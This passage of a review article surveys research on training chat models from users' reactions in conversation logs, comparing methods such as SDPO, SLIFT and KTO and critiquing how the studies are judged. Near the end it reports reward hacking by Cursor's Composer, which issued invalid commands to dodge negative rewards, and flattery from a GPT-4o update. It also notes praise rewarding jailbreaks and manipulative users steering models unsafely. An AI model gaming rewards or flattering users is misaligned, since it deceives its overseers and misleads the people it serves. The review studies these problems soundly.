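and training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" stays the same, its signal is zero. SDPO can thus correct part of an answer and leave the rest alone, whereas KTO treats the whole answer as bad.

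This also reduces the need to separate feedback from new requests. When a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?", the new question is unrelated to the email, and the signal is close to zero for every token. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this in a few illustrative conversations, not in a representative sample.

They also give a theoretical justification. If the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and users write in a certain idealized way, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a correction term. This argument is weaker than the experiments, because by Bayes' rule the complaint "That's wrong" is evidence that the preceding answer was wrong, so it should make wrong answers *more* probable. SDPO avoids this by prompting the model to use the future message as guidance for a better answer rather than to guess what the previous answer was.

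Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback dataset, and trained Qwen3-8B separately on 14,000 random conversations from WildChat. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Test | Before training | WildFeedback chats | Random WildChat chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
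| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the WildFeedback chats raised every score slightly. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points means about six more correct answers, and the paper gives no margins of error for these tests. The random chats gave smaller gains and slightly worse results in mathematics and coding. SDPO can work with unfiltered logs, but finding the conversations with feedback first is still worthwhile.

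Results for other models varied. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 in mathematics and coding. Two versions of Olmo3-7B, an open model, gained only 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when a model already understands well what a user's reaction implies. They didn't test SDPO with the users' messages shuffled between conversations, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on what people wrote.

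Plain imitation, through supervised fine-tuning on the logged answers in WildFeedback, lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. Many of those answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weaker than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

This limits what we can conclude from the 2024 experiments. Imitating chat logs helps a pretrained model that can't yet hold a conversation, but can badly damage an assistant that already writes better answers than those in the logs. Training only on praised answers might reduce the damage, but praise for an old model's answer doesn't mean it is better than what a new model would write.

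SDPO also cannot distinguish honest users from manipulative ones. Qwen3-4B adapted so quickly to simulated users who liked short, casual answers that, after 50 interactions, its answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use the same process to steer a model towards unsafe behavior.

Even an honest reaction may not apply to every future conversation. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each reaction into parts. Their system, SLIFT, uses hindsight training for the parts that any correct answer would have needed, such as a factual correction. A separate adapter learns when to apply optional preferences, such as a request for a cooking analogy. SLIFT ignores everything else.

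With simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while Li and colleagues' version of SDPO reached only 49.6. But simulated users give unusually helpful feedback. Li and colleagues found feedback that was relevant, specific and possible to act on in 97.0% of the simulated tasks, compared with 50.4% of the real ones. When they trained the 14-billion-parameter model Ministral3 on real chats, it gained 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.8 on IFEval.

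## Testing whether the feedback adds anything

Training on chat logs can improve a model even if users' reactions contribute nothing. To measure what the reactions add, researchers have to compare versions of the model made with and without them. They also need a reliable way to decide which version is better, and Liu and colleagues disagree with Choshen's group about how to do that.

### Redoing criticized answers

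In November 2025, Liu and colleagues presented the most direct challenge to the group's 2024 paper. They took 1,000 exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat in which a user had criticized an answer. GPT-4o-mini then answered each request twice, once given the request, the old answer and the user's reaction (the informed answer), and once given only the request (the fresh answer). The reward model FsfairX compared the two answers, once with the user's reaction in its input and once without.

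| Comparison | LMSYS, reaction shown | LMSYS, reaction hidden | WildChat, reaction shown | WildChat, reaction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer beats old answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Informed answer beats old answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Informed answer beats fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

GPT-4o-mini's answers easily beat those of the older models in the logs, but the answers it wrote when given the user's complaint did not beat the ones it wrote without it. Even when the reward model was given what the user had wanted, the answers written with the complaint won slightly less than half the time.

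The results with the reaction hidden are harder to interpret. Suppose someone asks for a sorting function, gets one in Python, and replies that they wanted Java. The informed answer will be in Java, but a reward model given only the original request has no information that favors Java.

The informed version saw the old answer as well as the complaint, and a model shown a weak answer may patch it instead of writing a better one. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version that saw the old answer without the complaint, so we can't tell whether the old answer or the complaint held the informed answers back.

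They then fine-tuned two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 new answers at a time. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer requests from WildBench. These are the scores after training on new answers to criticized requests:

| Model and source of requests | MT-Bench, fresh | MT-Bench, informed | WildBench, fresh | WildBench, informed |
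|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The informed answers gave better results in three of four cases on MT-Bench and worse results in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because WildBench requests are long and already make clear what the user wants. During training, the model is given only the request but has to reproduce an answer shaped by a complaint that isn't included. In the sorting example, it would learn to write Java when nobody had asked for it. Training a model to guess what users haven't stated may make it follow their explicit instructions less closely.

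Choosing criticized requests was no better than choosing requests at random. When both sets of requests had fresh answers, the random requests led to higher scores in all four WildBench comparisons, though only one difference was too large to attribute to chance.

Liu and colleagues also tried KTO, as the group had in 2024. It raised Mistral's MT-Bench score from 3.09 to 3.88 with LMSYS data and to 5.08 with WildChat data, but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 and 24.3 respectively. Mistral was initially a very poor assistant and Vicuna a reasonable one, so this fits the earlier evidence that chat logs mostly help models that can't yet hold a conversation. The group's own gains with KTO were also for Mistral.

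### Planted errors and real complaints

In their September 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that feedback does help but the LLM judges fail to detect the benefit. To show this, they planted errors in answers so that they would know what was wrong.

They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, removing an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes everyone. Gemini also wrote the short complaint that a user might type. Annotators checked 64 of the faulty answers and agreed that 92% were wrong. The same method worked for only 59% of 32 creative writing samples, so the main results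 exclude creative writing.

For a more realistic test, the group extracted complaints from English conversations in ShareLM. Gemini removed personal wishes and kept the 47.9% of complaints it judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer with and without the complaint. Both versions saw the old answer, which fixes the flaw in Liu and colleagues' comparison. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, evaluated the revisions in two ways:

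- In the resolution test, it saw the complaint, the old answer and one revision, and decided whether the revision addressed the complaint.
- In the pairwise test, it saw the conversation and both revisions, but not the complaint, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

| | Planted errors, Gemini | Planted errors, Qwen | Real complaints, Gemini | Real complaints, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved without feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% | 70% | 26% |
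| Resolved with feedback | 95.6% | 80.8% | 89% | 53% |
| Judge prefers informed revision | 27.2% | 51.2% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge prefers uninformed revision | 37.8% | 34.3% | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge prefers informed revision where only it resolved the issue | 54.6% | 80.8% | 34.0% | 54.0% |

Qwen's resolution rates for planted errors, 49.2% and 80.8%, come from the paper's tables and match its results for the four error types, but the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9%.

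Feedback raised the resolution rate in every column, yet the judge preferred the uninformed revisions in three of the four. The judge could reasonably do so if both revisions fixed the problem and the uninformed one was better written, so the last row is limited to cases where only the informed revision passed the resolution test. For real complaints, the judge still chose the informed revision in just 34% of these cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

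When the judge compared an answer containing a planted error with the otherwise identical original, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But a revision changes much more than the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback more often changed style, while those made with it more often changed content. They also took the revisions made without feedback that still contained the error and had Gemini revise them again. The judge preferred a second revision without feedback to one with feedback by 57% to 29%, so the extra polish seems to have influenced it more than the correction did.

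The group also suspects that models are worse at judging problems they can't solve. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the corrected answer in 88% of cases where it could fix the error without help, but in only 72% of those where it needed the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that the feedback contains information the models lack, so developers couldn't get the same benefit by having a model train itself.

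### How far the reply holds up

The test with planted errors is good evidence that models can use a correction. Human annotators and the resolution judge agreed well on these cases (kappa 0.81). But the complaints in the main test include instructions for fixing the error, so it isn't surprising that they help. Real users often say much less, and only 18 of the 101 cases in the 2024 hand count were corrections. When a simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, the gain fell from 9.3 to 3.4 points for Gemini and from 31.6 to 10.3 for Qwen.

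The bias against informed revisions also varies a lot between models. In a smaller test with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the informed revision in 95.2% of the cases where only that revision had fixed the planted error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this a consistent trend, but a judge that is right in 95% of these cases can usually detect the feedback's effect.

The evidence from real complaints is weaker because the resolution judge and the human annotators agreed on those cases with a kappa of only 0.24. For example, if both had called 70% of the revisions successful, they would have agreed on about 68% of cases, when chance alone would produce 58%.

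This matters most for the cases that the informed revision supposedly should have won, because the resolution judge selected them. Suppose that only the informed revision fixes the problem in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the two revisions are equally good in the other 900. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, the judge will select about 81 of the 100, but will also wrongly select about 81 of the 900. Half of the selected cases would then have no right answer, because the two revisions are equally good.

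Something like this may have happened with Gemini's revisions. The judge preferred the informed version in 34.0% of the selected cases and in 32.5% of all cases, so the selection made almost no difference. Either the judge ignored whether the revision had fixed the problem, or many of the selected cases were mislabeled, and the paper's data aren't enough to tell which.

The design of the resolution test also favors the informed revision, because the test checks whether a revision made the change requested in the complaint, and only one of the two models had read the complaint. This is fair for planted errors, where the complaint is right. But real users can be mistaken, and a revision that follows a mistaken complaint may pass the test.

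The pairwise test has the opposite problem, because the judge never sees the complaint. Showing it to the judge is an obvious remedy, but the group reports no such comparison. Liu and colleagues showed the complaint to their reward model, which raised the informed answer's win rate from 19% to 48%. Jin and colleagues' results suggest something similar, since feedback helped much more when the judge had a profile of the user.

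Human judges could have resolved much of this, but the annotators found the pairwise comparisons too difficult. The answers were long and technical, and the annotators couldn't be sure that a revision hadn't introduced new errors.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues used all the negative feedback they detected, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded over half of theirs. Li and colleagues split real feedback into smaller pieces and sorted it more strictly. When Qwen3-8B did the sorting, 19% of the pieces were things any correct answer would have needed, 43% were optional improvements, and 38% gave no usable direction. Unfiltered feedback can therefore be a poor training signal even if part of it is very useful.

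Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models for the 2026 paper. They expect their findings to hold for training too, but a model that can follow a correction in its context won't necessarily learn a general lesson from training on it. Li and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues both got modest gains from training on real reactions, which supports the group's position more directly than anything in its own reply.

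### When users approve of bad answers

Praise poses a different problem from complaints, because users may like an answer for the wrong reasons. Using an automatic toxicity detector, Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both datasets. When they read some of these requests, they found users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate ones.

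In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the requests that led to praise were jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to continue. The praised answers that Choshen's group used for training in 2024 came from the same collection, so some may well have been harmful. The problem depends on who uses the site, though. In WildChat, praise tended to follow requests that were slightly better written than average.

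Ordinary users may also reward a model for agreeing with them, but the evidence for this comes from ratings and surveys, not from what people write in chats. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss political topics with one of four versions of the same model, and another 198 get feedback on their emails from one. When a simulated user pressed the model to change its answer, the version told to put accuracy first was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. But participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

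*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that risked undermining users' judgment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal that had kept this behavior in check.

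### When users can't see the result

A sincere and polite user can mislead a model too. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated 127 deployments of small Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, and in nearly all the runs it trained at night on the attempts judged successful. Some runs used the true outcome to judge success, while others relied on the model itself or on a separate "reader", a small model given the user's request and reaction but not the result.

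In the first tasks, set in a simulated online shop, models that trained on true successes improved from about 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week. When the simulated users behaved more like real people, three of the five runs with the reader fell to 3 points or less after one night, because the reader had misclassified polite goodbyes as approval. In one case, the model bought nothing, the user thanked it for trying and left, and the attempt became training data.

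Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes for success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the score of 63 for models trained on true outcomes. By day 60, those four runs dropped to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their training examples were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models trained on true outcomes, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline.

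Reading the feedback more accurately couldn't help in the second setting, a customer service test in which customers can't see the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it, even though it hadn't completed the task. The reader understood such customers correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

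Bad feedback may not explain all of that fall. Models of the same size trained only on true successes also dropped, from 23% to 13%. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. Kongsilp also did not include a run without training for comparison.

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Without the runs that used true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. Kongsilp calls the relationship partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

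The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 shop runs that used a reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 points or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never accepted any attempt. These were tiny models with simulated users, and they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A larger model that trains on thousands of conversations at once should be less sensitive to a single thank-you.

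Users can check some kinds of work more easily than others. Programmers, for example, often find out quickly whether code runs. Cursor, which trains its coding agent Composer on real use, argues that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a benchmark. But its rules for selecting data left a loophole. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures.
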